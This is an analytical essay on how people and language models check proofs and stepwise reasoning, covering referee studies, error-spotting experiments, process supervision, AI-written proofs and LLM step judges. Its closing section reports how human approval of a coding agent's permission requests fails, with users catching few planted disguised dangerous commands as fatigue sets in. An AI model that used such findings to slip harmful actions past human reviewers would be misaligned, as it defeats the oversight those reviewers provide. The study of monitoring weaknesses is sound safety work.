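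Andersen agrees that referees don't check every line, but argues that journals are justified in using a single referee to assess whether a proof is valid. She says referees compare each intermediate result with what they already know, and ask whether the author's tools are suited to proving it. Many small errors get into print this way, but fatal ones rarely do.

Nathanson and Andersen disagree mainly about what a published proof is for. If readers should be able to rely on every line, Nathanson is right, and even an easily repaired error counts against the literature. If they need only a true theorem and an argument that experts could repair, Andersen's standard is more reasonable. But her claim that fatal errors are rare rests on seven interviews, and a referee who misses a fatal error wouldn't know to mention it. Lamport's count of serious errors in published papers suggests she may be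 too optimistic. Someone who wants to certify a model's chain of reasoning also has to know that experts could repair it, and a quick check for plausibility doesn't establish that.

Mathematicians often want more than one referee's word before they accept a proof. In *Mathematicians' criteria for accepting theorems and proofs*, Dreher and Heinze (2018) asked 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at a prestigious research institute in Oberwolfach when they accept a theorem in their own work. They agreed most strongly that they accept a theorem when they have checked its proof step by step themselves, and least strongly that they accept it when it has appeared in a refereed journal. Full professors trusted journals less than postdocs did. People who had refereed at least three papers also trusted journals less than people who had refereed none, though only seven people had refereed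 none.

According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen, 2021), many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they use its result without checking the proof themselves. This makes sense if experts with different backgrounds read the same proof differently.

A second referee might often reach the same verdict as the first. Geist and colleagues measured agreement between referees on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One mathematics conference scored 0.78, and seven conferences in theoretical computer science, which also relies on proofs, scored between 0.20 and 0.56. Two neuroscience journals and two information-science conferences averaged 0.13. Mathematical referees may agree because proofs have objective faults and merits. They may also agree because they take the same shortcuts,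 in which case a second opinion adds less than it seems to. We can't tell from these scores, because they compare recommendations to accept or reject, which depend on importance as well as correctness.

### Belief after publication

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, not because someone has derived it line by line. An author explains a proof to colleagues, who look for weaknesses and pass it on if they find it interesting and convincing. After publication, other people read it, restate it in their own terms, find new proofs, generalize the theorem and connect it with other results. Confidence grows as the theorem survives this use. They were arguing against a plan to prove computer programs correct by formal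 methods. They said such proofs would be so long and tedious that nobody would read or discuss them, so this process would never begin.

Greiffenhagen's interviews largely support their account of mathematics. The editors he interviewed regarded publication as adding "a bit of certainty", and said that people usually discover mistakes when they try to use a result or prove it another way. Most often, the author finds the mistake. One interviewee was correcting the printer's proofs of his paper for a leading journal when he found a serious error that the referee had missed, and he withdrew the paper. The Clay Mathematics Institute applies the same idea to its million-dollar prizes by requiring a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance.

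Heinze (2010) is more sceptical. Most of the 40 German mathematicians he surveyed mainly trusted their own checking, and he wondered how far the community accepts theorems through a social process. But the same mathematicians said they often accepted a theorem if its proof had been in print for a long time and no contradiction had turned up. This depends on colleagues having used the theorem, though the mathematicians may not think of it as trusting their colleagues.

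Reuse tests a result only if later work would go wrong if the result were false. The groups that used Voevodsky's paper didn't notice its false lemma, probably because a weaker one was enough for everything they did. A paper that nobody uses doesn't become more certain with age. Some of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that errors in such papers don't matter. That may be true for mathematicians, but not for an engineer who is the first to need the theorem.

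### What carries over to a model's proof

A referee's knowledge of the subject is still useful when the author is a machine. An expert can notice that a lemma is too strong whoever wrote it, and a problem that people have failed to solve for decades probably has the same bottleneck for a model. The expert may be less sure where to look if the model takes a route that no one has tried. A reader who is given only steps 300 to 310 to approve can make little use of this knowledge, because choosing where to look requires the whole proof.

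**The author's record.** People can measure a model's record more precisely than a mathematician's, because they can check hundreds of its proofs and count the errors. This would give the error rate *e* that the earlier calculations had to assume. But referees have good reason to trust an author only in particular fields, and a model's error rate in algebra may likewise not hold in topology. A new version of the model may also have a different error rate.

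An author's good record also has a drawback. One editor said that the hardest cases are papers by very good mathematicians whose theorems everyone expects to be true but whose proofs fail in some deep and subtle way. As models improve, more of their remaining mistakes may be of this kind. Referees could then miss a larger share of them, which would offset some of the gain from having fewer mistakes. Referees can manage without the author's name. In 2022 the American Mathematical Society began withholding authors' names from referees at two of its journals.

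A careless passage in a human proof can be a sign of error because people tend to write differently when they are tired, rushed or unsure. This cue probably carries over badly to machine proofs. If Tao is right to worry about polished AI text, a model's proof may give no such warning. Its prose may still change in revealing ways near an error, but someone would have to establish this by comparing many correct and incorrect proofs. A referee's experience with human authors is no substitute for that comparison, and it could mislead if a model writes confidently about a step it hasn't justified.

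Referees can ask a model to fill in as many steps as they like when a proof looks too quick. But with a human author, they can usually assume that the author has worked out any omitted details. They can't assume this with a model, so they have to treat every omission as a possible gap that no one has worked through, and they lose much of the time they would save by skipping plausible passages.

All of Greiffenhagen's interviewees placed the main responsibility for correctness on the author. One editor put the author's share at 100% and the referee's at 85%. The reasons are partly practical, since authors know their own work far better than anyone else and risk their reputation if it is wrong. Referees therefore feel entitled to skip things. Editors disapproved of young mathematicians who wait for a journal to accept a result before trusting it themselves, and one asked who else could vouch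 for a theorem if its own authors won't.

A model has no career to lose if its proof is wrong. A person who submits the proof can take responsibility for it, but that reassures a referee only if the person understands the proof well enough to defend it. People who submit AI-generated proofs they can't judge, as some did to the Erdős problems database, are asking volunteers for the service those editors refuse to provide. In such a case the referee can't rely on the submitter to have checked the proof, and ought to read more of it than referees normally do.

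Later use by other people tests a theorem in the same way whether a person or a model proved it, so this safeguard still works for results that many mathematicians want. It is unlikely to keep up with hundreds of new papers at a time, most of which will find few readers. Authors find their own mistakes more often than anyone else does, so the safeguard is also weaker if the person who submitted the proof never works with the result again. Other models could test the theorem by deriving it another way or working out consequences that might contradict known facts, but if they only cited it as established, they would pass on any error.

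Outside mathematics, a chain of reasoning may never be reused. Reasoning about one patient's treatment or one company's contract is applied once, so the people who approve it can't count on a later reader to find what they missed.

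## Experiments: how well people spot wrong steps

To measure how many errors readers miss, experimenters have to know where the errors are. They either use arguments in which they have already found flaws or plant flaws themselves. If they include sound arguments, they can also count how often readers reject one.

### The same arguments, read by students and mathematicians

Selden and Selden interviewed eight American undergraduates taking a first course on writing proofs for *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003). Each student judged four short arguments for the theorem that, for any positive whole number n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Earlier students had written the arguments for a take-home test.

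- The *correct proof* supposes that n is not a multiple of 3, so that it leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, and shows that n² then leaves a remainder of 1.
- The *muddled argument* considers odd and even numbers separately, for no clear reason, and uses the letter n for two different numbers in one equation.
- The *backwards argument* assumes that n is a multiple of 3 and shows that n² is one too.
- The *gap argument* writes n × n = 3x, where x is a whole number, and immediately concludes that 3 divides n.

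In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave these arguments to eight research mathematicians at an American university, followed by up to four harder ones. Weber wrote one of the harder ones, the *primes argument*, with a deliberate error. It is meant to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. If there were only finitely many, multiplying them together and adding 4 would give a number that also leaves a remainder of 1. The next step is the false claim that every number that leaves a remainder of 1 has a prime factor that does too. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. The theorem is true, and the rest of the reasoning is fine.

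Inglis and Alcock's *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012) used all five arguments and a sixth from calculus. The readers were 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University in England. Each read alone, with no time limit, at a screen that recorded their eye movements. The table shows how many readers rejected each of the five arguments.

| Argument | 8 US students, at first | The same 8, at the end | 18 UK students | 8 US mathematicians | 12 UK mathematicians |
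|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 4 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Backwards | 2 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Primes | – | – | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Gap | 4 | 6 | 14 | 5 | 7 |
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 5 |

The mathematicians judged the muddled, backwards and primes arguments 60 times in total and rejected them every time. The British students approved them 28 times out of 54, a miss rate of 52%. They also rejected the correct proof 39% of the time, so their verdicts were a poor guide to whether an argument was sound. A mathematician could supply the gap argument's missing reason in a sentence, yet the students were most likely to reject this argument, perhaps because a missing reason is easier to notice than a bad one.

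Weber's other three arguments were valid. His mathematicians accepted them eight times, never rejected them, and reached no firm verdict five times. Anyone who runs a stepwise approval process has to decide how to treat steps that reviewers neither accept nor reject.

The American students improved during their interviews. Counting the gap argument as flawed, they at first rejected 10 of 24 flawed arguments, approved eight and were unsure about six. By the end they rejected 18 and approved six. Most of the improvement came from students who had been unsure, since wrong approvals fell by only two. The interviewer, who was also their teacher, asked questions, encouraged them to reread and finally stopped accepting "unsure" as an answer. One student spent 15 minutes on the muddled argument and still approved it, objecting only to a small error in notation.

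These students mostly noticed slips in algebra and notation, and seldom noticed that an argument proved the wrong statement. Only two pointed out that the backwards argument proves the converse of the theorem, and they were the same two who had proved the theorem themselves before reading. Trying to prove a claim first may therefore help a reader check someone else's proof. But one of these two also misread the muddled argument, apparently because it reminded her of a false start of her own.

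Readers can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In an earlier experiment that Weber recounts, he and Lara Alcock gave 13 undergraduates a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason. The reason matters as much as the verdict when an author has to revise a rejected step.

### What happens at each line

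Weber asked his mathematicians to think aloud and counted 225 occasions when one of them read a claim whose validity they could judge. They accepted 122 claims immediately without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. In the remaining 77 cases, they hesitated and then found a reason to accept the claim. Only 15 of those reasons amounted to a proof, while 33 were informal explanations, 19 relied on examples, and 10 fitted no category.

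One mathematician wanted to check the claim that every positive whole number is an odd number multiplied by a power of 2 (counting 1 as a power of 2). He tried a few numbers, said that 6 was 2 cubed times 3, and decided that the claim sounded reasonable. The claim is true, but his arithmetic was wrong, since 2 cubed times 3 is 24. He also accepted a claim about all even numbers after testing it on 2.

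These shortcuts didn't lead anyone to approve a clearly wrong argument, probably because the mathematicians knew which claims to be suspicious of. But someone who later counts the ticks can't tell whether a mathematician proved the step, tried one example or found it familiar.

At Loughborough, the mathematicians and students did not differ significantly in reading time. The mathematicians shifted their gaze between lines about 50% more often than the students, mostly between neighbouring lines. On the primes argument, they were especially likely to look back at the previous line and return when the new line needed an unstated reason. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for mathematicians. Inglis and Alcock infer that the mathematicians worked harder to find the reasons connecting one line to the next. The result suggests that a screen that presents steps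 one at a time should keep earlier steps visible, although eye movements can't show whether a reader found the reason.

Seven of Weber's eight mathematicians began by working out what kind of proof they were reading, and several said they read through a whole proof before checking its details. As in the eye-tracking study of research papers, the eye movements at Loughborough didn't show this first read-through. On average, mathematicians there first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, though the proofs may have been too short to need a read-through.

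### Planted errors in medical papers

Researchers have run larger experiments with reviewers for medical journals. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a drug trial, containing 10 major and 13 minor errors, and received 203 reviews of it. Reviewers who recommended rejection identified 39% of the major errors, those who wanted a revision identified 30%, and those who recommended acceptance identified 17%. About two-thirds of all reviewers did not notice that the results did not support the report's conclusions.

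Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) planted eight weaknesses in a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Whether reviewers knew who the authors were, or had to sign their reports, did not affect how many weaknesses they found.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a workshop, a self-study package or no training. All the reviewers were given the same three papers, each containing nine major errors. Training made only a slight difference. Across all three groups, reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.7 and 3.0 in the later two.

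A miss rate of about 70% is worse than that of the British mathematics students, but the two are hard to compare because reviewers who have found two fatal flaws may not bother to list the other seven. The medical experiments also didn't measure false alarms, since every paper was flawed.

Even so, only 15 of Baxt's reviewers recommended accepting the paper. If a reviewer misses each of ten major errors about two-thirds of the time, independently, the chance of missing all ten is between 1% and 2%. Readers who overlook most errors can therefore be good at rejecting very bad work. They are much less useful for checking a long argument with a single wrong step, because they have only one error to notice.

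### Missed errors and different standards

All eight mathematicians in Weber's study noticed that the gap argument lacked a reason for concluding that 3 divides n. They also knew a theorem that justifies this conclusion: if a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. They disagreed about whether a student in that course should be allowed to use the theorem without saying so. Two accepted the argument, five rejected it, and one said it depended on what the class had already proved.

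At Loughborough, six mathematicians accepted the calculus argument, a proof of the formula for the integral of 1/x, and six rejected it. One mathematician who discussed it objected that textbooks usually define the logarithm by this integral and then derive the properties of e, while the argument took those properties for granted. She expected the argument to work but could not tell which definitions it started from.

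Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*) asked 109 mathematicians whether a short calculus argument was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it were then shown an objection. If they had simply missed an error, most should have changed their minds, but they usually kept their verdict. Some may have been reluctant to admit a mistake, but the difference between pure and applied mathematicians suggests that differing standards explain at least part of the disagreement.

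Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments and found that how much they disagreed depended on the type of argument. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98% accepted each of two ordinary textbook proofs, and more than 98% rejected an argument that relied only on examples. But 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof, and 39% accepted a proof that consisted of a picture.

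Adding readers to a stepwise review can help catch overlooked errors, but it won't settle whether an author may leave out a reason. The review's organizer has to decide beforehand which theorems a step may use and how much reasoning it may omit. Otherwise, a chain may pass one panel and fail another even though both panels noticed the same things.

The measured miss rate also depends on the standard applied. If the argument with the gap counts as flawed, the mathematicians in the two studies approved 7 of 80 flawed arguments, or about 9%. If it doesn't, they approved none of the 60 flawed arguments.

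### Trusted names and remaining doubts

In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejia-Ramos found that mathematicians rated an argument more highly when they believed J. E. Littlewood had written it. An expert's name also made arguments more persuasive to undergraduates. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos propose that a name matters only if the reader is already uncertain about the argument. If so, a trusted author has the most influence over the steps that most need an independent check.

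Their experiments measured how persuasive people found arguments, not how many errors they missed. In medicine, hiding the authors' names did not help reviewers find more weaknesses. Six of the eight mathematicians Weber interviewed said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. One said that if a step in a mathematician's proof looked odd, he would assume it was probably right and work hard to justify it, but he would put less effort into a student's. A reader who trusts a model might also work harder on an odd step, but mainly to find reasons for accepting it.

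A reader may also approve a proof and still have doubts. Weber, Mejia-Ramos and Volpe (2022) showed 16 advanced doctoral students several kinds of evidence for a mathematical claim, including a proof, and asked how convinced they were. Some still had doubts after reading the proof and used examples to reduce them. This fits the view of Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) that mathematicians are sometimes not fully convinced by the proofs they read.

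In the experiment with 109 mathematicians, those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. If reviewers recorded their confidence, hesitant approvals could go to another reader.

### From ten lines to a hundred steps

These miss rates come from short, complete arguments, so they are only rough substitutes for the miss rate at one step of a long chain. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that a model gets 2% of its steps wrong, errors are independent and readers never reject a good step. With the British students' miss rate of 52%, about 1% of the approved steps are wrong, and an approved chain of 100 steps has a 35% chance of being free of errors, compared with 13% for an unchecked chain.

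The mathematicians caught every clear error, but 60 judgements are too few to show that they always would. Even if their true miss rate were 5%, they would catch all 60 about one time in twenty. At a 5% miss rate, the approved chain is sound 90% of the time. Counting the gap argument as flawed gives a miss rate of 9%, and the approved chain is then sound 84% of the time.

Rejecting sound work is a practical problem too. The mathematicians rejected the correct proof 6 times out of 20, partly because they disliked its presentation. If readers independently rejected each lemma in a sound ten-lemma chain at that rate, all ten would pass less than 3% of the time. Clearer writing would probably help a good deal.

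The mathematicians' perfect record is also limited evidence, because it covers only three arguments. Two contained beginners' mistakes, and the third contained a false statement that a reader can refute with the number 9. Readers missed the errors of Kempe and Voevodsky despite far more careful study. Planted errors can be too easy to find if they don't fit the surrounding text. They can also be unusually hard to find, because changing one line of a good proof leaves none of the careless writing that can reveal a real author's mistake. A model's errors may not be as easy to find as either kind.

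Long chains also require longer attention than the proofs in Weber's study, none of which took anyone more than 20 minutes. In a wartime experiment on fatigue, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each half-hour after that.

Rare errors may be harder to notice even for someone who isn't tired. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. At least half of the arguments in the Loughborough experiment were flawed, whereas a reader of a good model's chain might approve 50 correct steps before reaching a wrong one. Watching a clock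 and searching a picture are very different from following a proof, so these numbers don't transfer directly. Still, they suggest it is risky to assume that a miss rate measured on six short arguments would hold for 500 steps.

The readers of the mathematical arguments also had little at stake. The Loughborough participants received £8 each, and no one would later rely on their verdicts. A referee who expects colleagues to use a theorem may read more carefully, though requiring medical reviewers to sign their reports did not make them find more weaknesses.

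All of these readers also saw the complete argument. In stepwise approval, a person may see only a few lines around the step they are judging. The experiment with errors planted in 95 proofs compared these two ways of reading, but its judges were language models. Researchers could repeat it with people, vary the length of the proofs, and leave most steps correct, as they would be in a good model's work.

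## How people have judged AI-written reasoning

People have been marking individual steps of model-written solutions since at least 2022, mostly to produce training data. Those early labels cover school and competition problems with known answers. In 2026 experts also began to read AI-written proofs of open research problems in large numbers, without an answer key.

### Labelling steps to train models

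*Process supervision* trains or grades a model on the correctness of its individual steps, while *outcome supervision* uses only the final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two on school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Annotators read a model's solution and marked the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step contained a false statement, or if nobody could reach the right answer without undoing the step. This produced roughly 10,000 step labels.

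A model that learned from people's worked solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and one that learned only from whether its answers were right got 23.5%. The models differed more in their reasoning, which was faulty for 11.4% of the first model's correct answers and 19.8% of the second's. The study's lowest rates were 12.7% for wrong answers and 3.4% for faulty reasoning behind correct ones, achieved when a separate scoring model picked the best of many solutions.

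For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels at OpenAI, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. Labellers saw the problem, a solution divided into steps, and the correct final answer, but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one route. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral (for ambiguous cases) and stopped at the first wrong step. The researchers deliberately sent them many wrong solutions that the current scoring model had scored highly.

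The researchers used these labels to train a model to estimate the probability that each step is correct. The model scored a whole solution by multiplying those probabilities, much as the earlier calculations did to get (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. For each of 500 test problems, the researchers generated nearly 2,000 solutions and kept the one with the highest score, which had the right answer 78.2% of the time. The figure was 72.4% when they used a scoring model trained only on final answers, and 69.6% when they took the most common answer. The comparison between the two scoring models isn't entirely fair because they were trained on different sets of solutions, but process supervision also did better in a smaller, better-controlled experiment.

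Step labels are clearly useful for training, which can tolerate some wrong labels because it averages over so many. But a single wrong approval can be enough to certify a faulty chain. Unlike reviewers of a new theorem, the labellers also knew that a solution contained a mistake if it ended in the wrong number, and could keep looking until they found it.

### How reliable the labels are

Labelling harder solutions takes much longer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *Hard2Verify*, a test for automatic step checkers, from leading models' solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours on the 200 solutions, which have nearly 1,900 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, a chain of 500 steps would take more than 130 hours, many times what referees usually spend on a paper.

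For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), people with olympiad experience judged more than 5,000 model-written proofs, each as a whole, as correct or incorrect. When two of them graded the same proof, they gave the same verdict 90.4% of the time. If graders are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because two graders who make the same mistake count as agreeing. The best language-model judge in mid-2025 matched the human verdicts in 85.4% of cases, so models were already close to people at this task.

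These proofs were short and their problems had known solutions, so the error rate for new research proofs is probably higher than 5%.

### First Proof and the Erdős problems

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had solved all ten but kept the solutions encrypted for about a week so that AI developers could attempt the problems without finding the answers online.

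OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems, and people chose some of the submitted proofs from several attempts. After consulting experts, the company thought at least five of the proofs were probably correct. It had also believed its proof for problem 2 until it read the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. People who knew the field and had every reason to be careful had therefore approved an incorrect proof.

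Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that DeepMind's system Aletheia solved six of the ten FirstProof problems, in the judgement of most of the experts who read its proofs. It offered no solution to the other four. The experts were unanimous on every accepted proof except the one for problem 8. If one objection had been enough to reject a proof, the count would have been five.

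A larger DeepMind study had a much lower success rate. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on 700 problems that the Erdős database listed as open. The system's own checker, which reads proofs in ordinary prose, narrowed the results to 212 candidates for people to examine. People reached a clear verdict on 200 of them:

| Verdict | Candidates |
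|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

More than two-thirds of the proofs that had passed the automatic check were badly wrong. The 50 arguments in the middle row matter even more for stepwise approval. They were valid, so a panel could have correctly approved every step and still missed that they answered the wrong question. Noticing this required knowing what Erdős was likely to have meant. Of the remaining 13 proofs, only five appeared to be new solutions. The other eight were for problems that already had solutions in the literature.

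The success rates of the two projects aren't directly comparable. In First Proof, mathematicians chose problems they had been able to solve, while some of the Erdős problems had gone unsolved for decades and others were only loosely stated. Both projects had enough experts for the number of proofs they needed to check.

### 722 papers at once

OpenAI's release of October 2026 was too large for that. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, reports that the repository sorts the 722 papers into 372 families of problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives the same number. Other reports differ. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s count of 377 results.

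The numbering may explain part of the difference. Xie's selection includes a family numbered 376, but the list skips some numbers, so the highest number overstates how many families there are. For example, the theoretical computer science section of *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website, goes from 122 to 124. The correct figure, 372, counts families rather than problems, and some families cover more than one conjecture.

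OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It therefore published results on roughly one in eleven of them. That fraction is little evidence of how many published proofs are right, because their accuracy depends on how well the company separated good attempts from bad ones.

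OpenAI made the first withdrawals within a day, removing three papers on 7 October, including one on Weil classes in algebraic geometry, because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. A reader who checked only those two papers could have approved every step in them by treating the construction as an established result. By 8 October OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen other papers, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge.

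Three withdrawals out of 722 papers (0.4%) do not establish the error rate, because people have probably read only a small share of the papers from beginning to end. Nobody has published a count. The repository's catalogue lists their review status as "unchecked", as Xie notes, and its introduction warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematics, complains that OpenAI did not check all the papers itself.

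Referees spend about nine hours on an average paper, so 722 papers would take one person about 6,500 hours, more than three years of full-time work. Some of these papers run to 170 or 200 pages, so the real total is probably much higher. Xie's survey covers 38 families, chosen because their problems are famous. A language model read the paper for each family and described its main ideas, and a later review checked the theorem statements and selected arguments. The survey helps specialists decide where to begin, which may be the most useful thing anyone can do with so many papers in a few days. Xie does not present it as verification.

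A check of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems suggests that undetected errors are common. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a checking system that runs on language models, found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision in all eleven cases, so the errors were more like those in Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture than those in Plemelj's. Eleven such papers aren't a random sample, but this is still a poor result for a certificate that is supposed to mean every step is correct.

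Unread proofs also come from sources other than OpenAI. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a website where mathematicians can examine and correct AI-written arguments. Trombetti has posted several there, claiming solutions to problems in group theory, and says openly that he hasn't checked every detail. This is a reasonable way to ask for readers, but anyone who finds such a paper online needs to know that the mathematician named beside it may not have approved its steps.

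### Language models as step judges

Because so few human readers are available, developers increasingly ask language models to judge the steps. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested this on 21 AI-written proofs of First Proof problems, of which experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid.

Sun's system divides a proof into steps and has a model derive each one in more detail. The model must list what the step uses from earlier in the proof and from outside it. For every outside result, the model must give a proof or a precise source and confirm that the result applies. The system accepts a proof only if every step passes. It rejects a proof if it confirms an error or makes no progress on the remaining steps after five further attempts. The table compares its results with those of simpler methods, averaged over three runs.

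| Method | Valid proofs confirmed, out of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4, Sun's step-level system | 8 | 10 |

The strict system rejected all ten invalid proofs, including one that every simpler method accepted. But the strict system and the plain sentence-by-sentence method each got 18 of 21 verdicts right overall. A perfect score on ten invalid proofs is also compatible with a true miss rate as high as 26%. Most of the invalid proofs were included because experts had found unambiguous errors in them, so the set contains few of the doubtful cases that referees find hardest. One of the proofs counted as valid was apparently Aletheia's solution to problem 8, on which the experts had disagreed.

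The system failed to confirm three valid proofs. Two of them, both for problem 10, divide by numbers that the stated conditions allow to be zero. The experts assumed that these numbers are positive, as they usually are in practice. The third, for problem 7, relies on a convention in its field about which groups are under discussion. Sun calls such rejections pedantic, but under the rule that Saldivar and Slivinski propose, a step judge should reject division by anything that nobody has shown to be nonzero. Like the mathematicians who disagreed about the gap argument, the experts and the system seem to have applied different standards.

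A much simpler test did even better. Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, and it classified all 21 proofs correctly. But Sun suspects that the model's training data included published discussion of the First Proof problems. If so, the result is weak evidence of how well the model would judge a new proof.

Checking steps with a model also costs money. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) ran Saldivar and Slivinski's system with small, freely available models on 100 graduate-level science questions. Without checking, 56.3% of first answers were right. The system certified an answer in only 35% of attempts, but 87.6% of those answers were right. It generated more than eight times as much text per problem as answering without checking did.

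They then used a similar amount of computing to ask each question eight times and keep only answers on which enough attempts agreed. At the same 35% coverage, 82.9% of the answers kept by this voting were right. Step checking did about five points better, but the difference could easily be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 8 points in favour of voting to 19 points in favour of step checking. On an easier set of mathematics problems, step checking raised accuracy by at most 5 points and left between 13% and 27% of attempts unanswered.

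In one diagnostic run from the study, 52 of 88 completed problems failed before any judge saw a step, because the system couldn't turn the answer into a valid chain. Counting these failures as rejections would overstate how much the judges were doing. About half of the chains certified in the study passed only after the system added an assumption, such as a choice of units, that it classified as standard in the field. Of the chains that needed no such addition, 96% had the right answer, compared with 78% of the others. The two groups contain different questions, so the added assumptions may not have caused the difference. It would still be sensible for anyone relying on an approved chain to check which steps passed without an added assumption.

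Gupta and colleagues also had other language models audit the certified chains without the answer key. One auditor read all 105 chains and rejected 25 that had the right answer, but without human verdicts, nobody knows how many of those rejections were justified. Pairs of small auditors agreed hardly more than chance would predict. A pair of stronger commercial models agreed more, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 57 chains were audited by both.

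Using several models doesn't guarantee independent checks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking, with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on an older OpenAI model, then found one that affected three places. If each round had an independent 30% chance of missing the error, all twelve would miss it about once in two million times. The models probably tended to miss the same errors, or this one was so hard to see that each round had little chance of finding it. A single reported case can't show how often this happens.

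Models can also help people find errors in human work. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after posting the draft Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

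No person could have read 940 pages of new mathematics carefully in eight hours, so models clearly help people find suspicious passages faster. Vakil doesn't say in the note whether the problems were fatal, or how many of the models' other objections were groundless. Finding one real error is also easier than certifying the whole work. A reader can confirm a reported error by studying a few pages, but if the models had reported no errors, readers would have had to take all 940 pages on trust.

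### Approving a coding agent's requests

The largest body of data on people approving a machine's work one item at a time comes from programming. A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and many agents ask for permission before each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the requests lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests.

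We can infer almost nothing about the miss rate from that number alone. Anthropic says that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfectly attentive user would then approve 99.9% of requests, only 0.1 percentage points fewer than a user who approved everything without reading it. Some of the 3% that users turn down may also be harmless actions they didn't want.

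Measuring how many dangerous requests people miss requires planting some. Anthropic did this with disguised commands, according to Hyrax, a software vendor. People caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier caught 89%. People's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a steeper decline than Mackworth found among his clock watchers. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. Commands disguised to fool people may also be harder to spot than ordinary mistakes.

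Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Users can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they are better at finding errors in plans than in single commands. They may still read a plan more carefully, because it is one substantial document about what they want done, while a single command is a small interruption. That would support giving reviewers larger units to approve.

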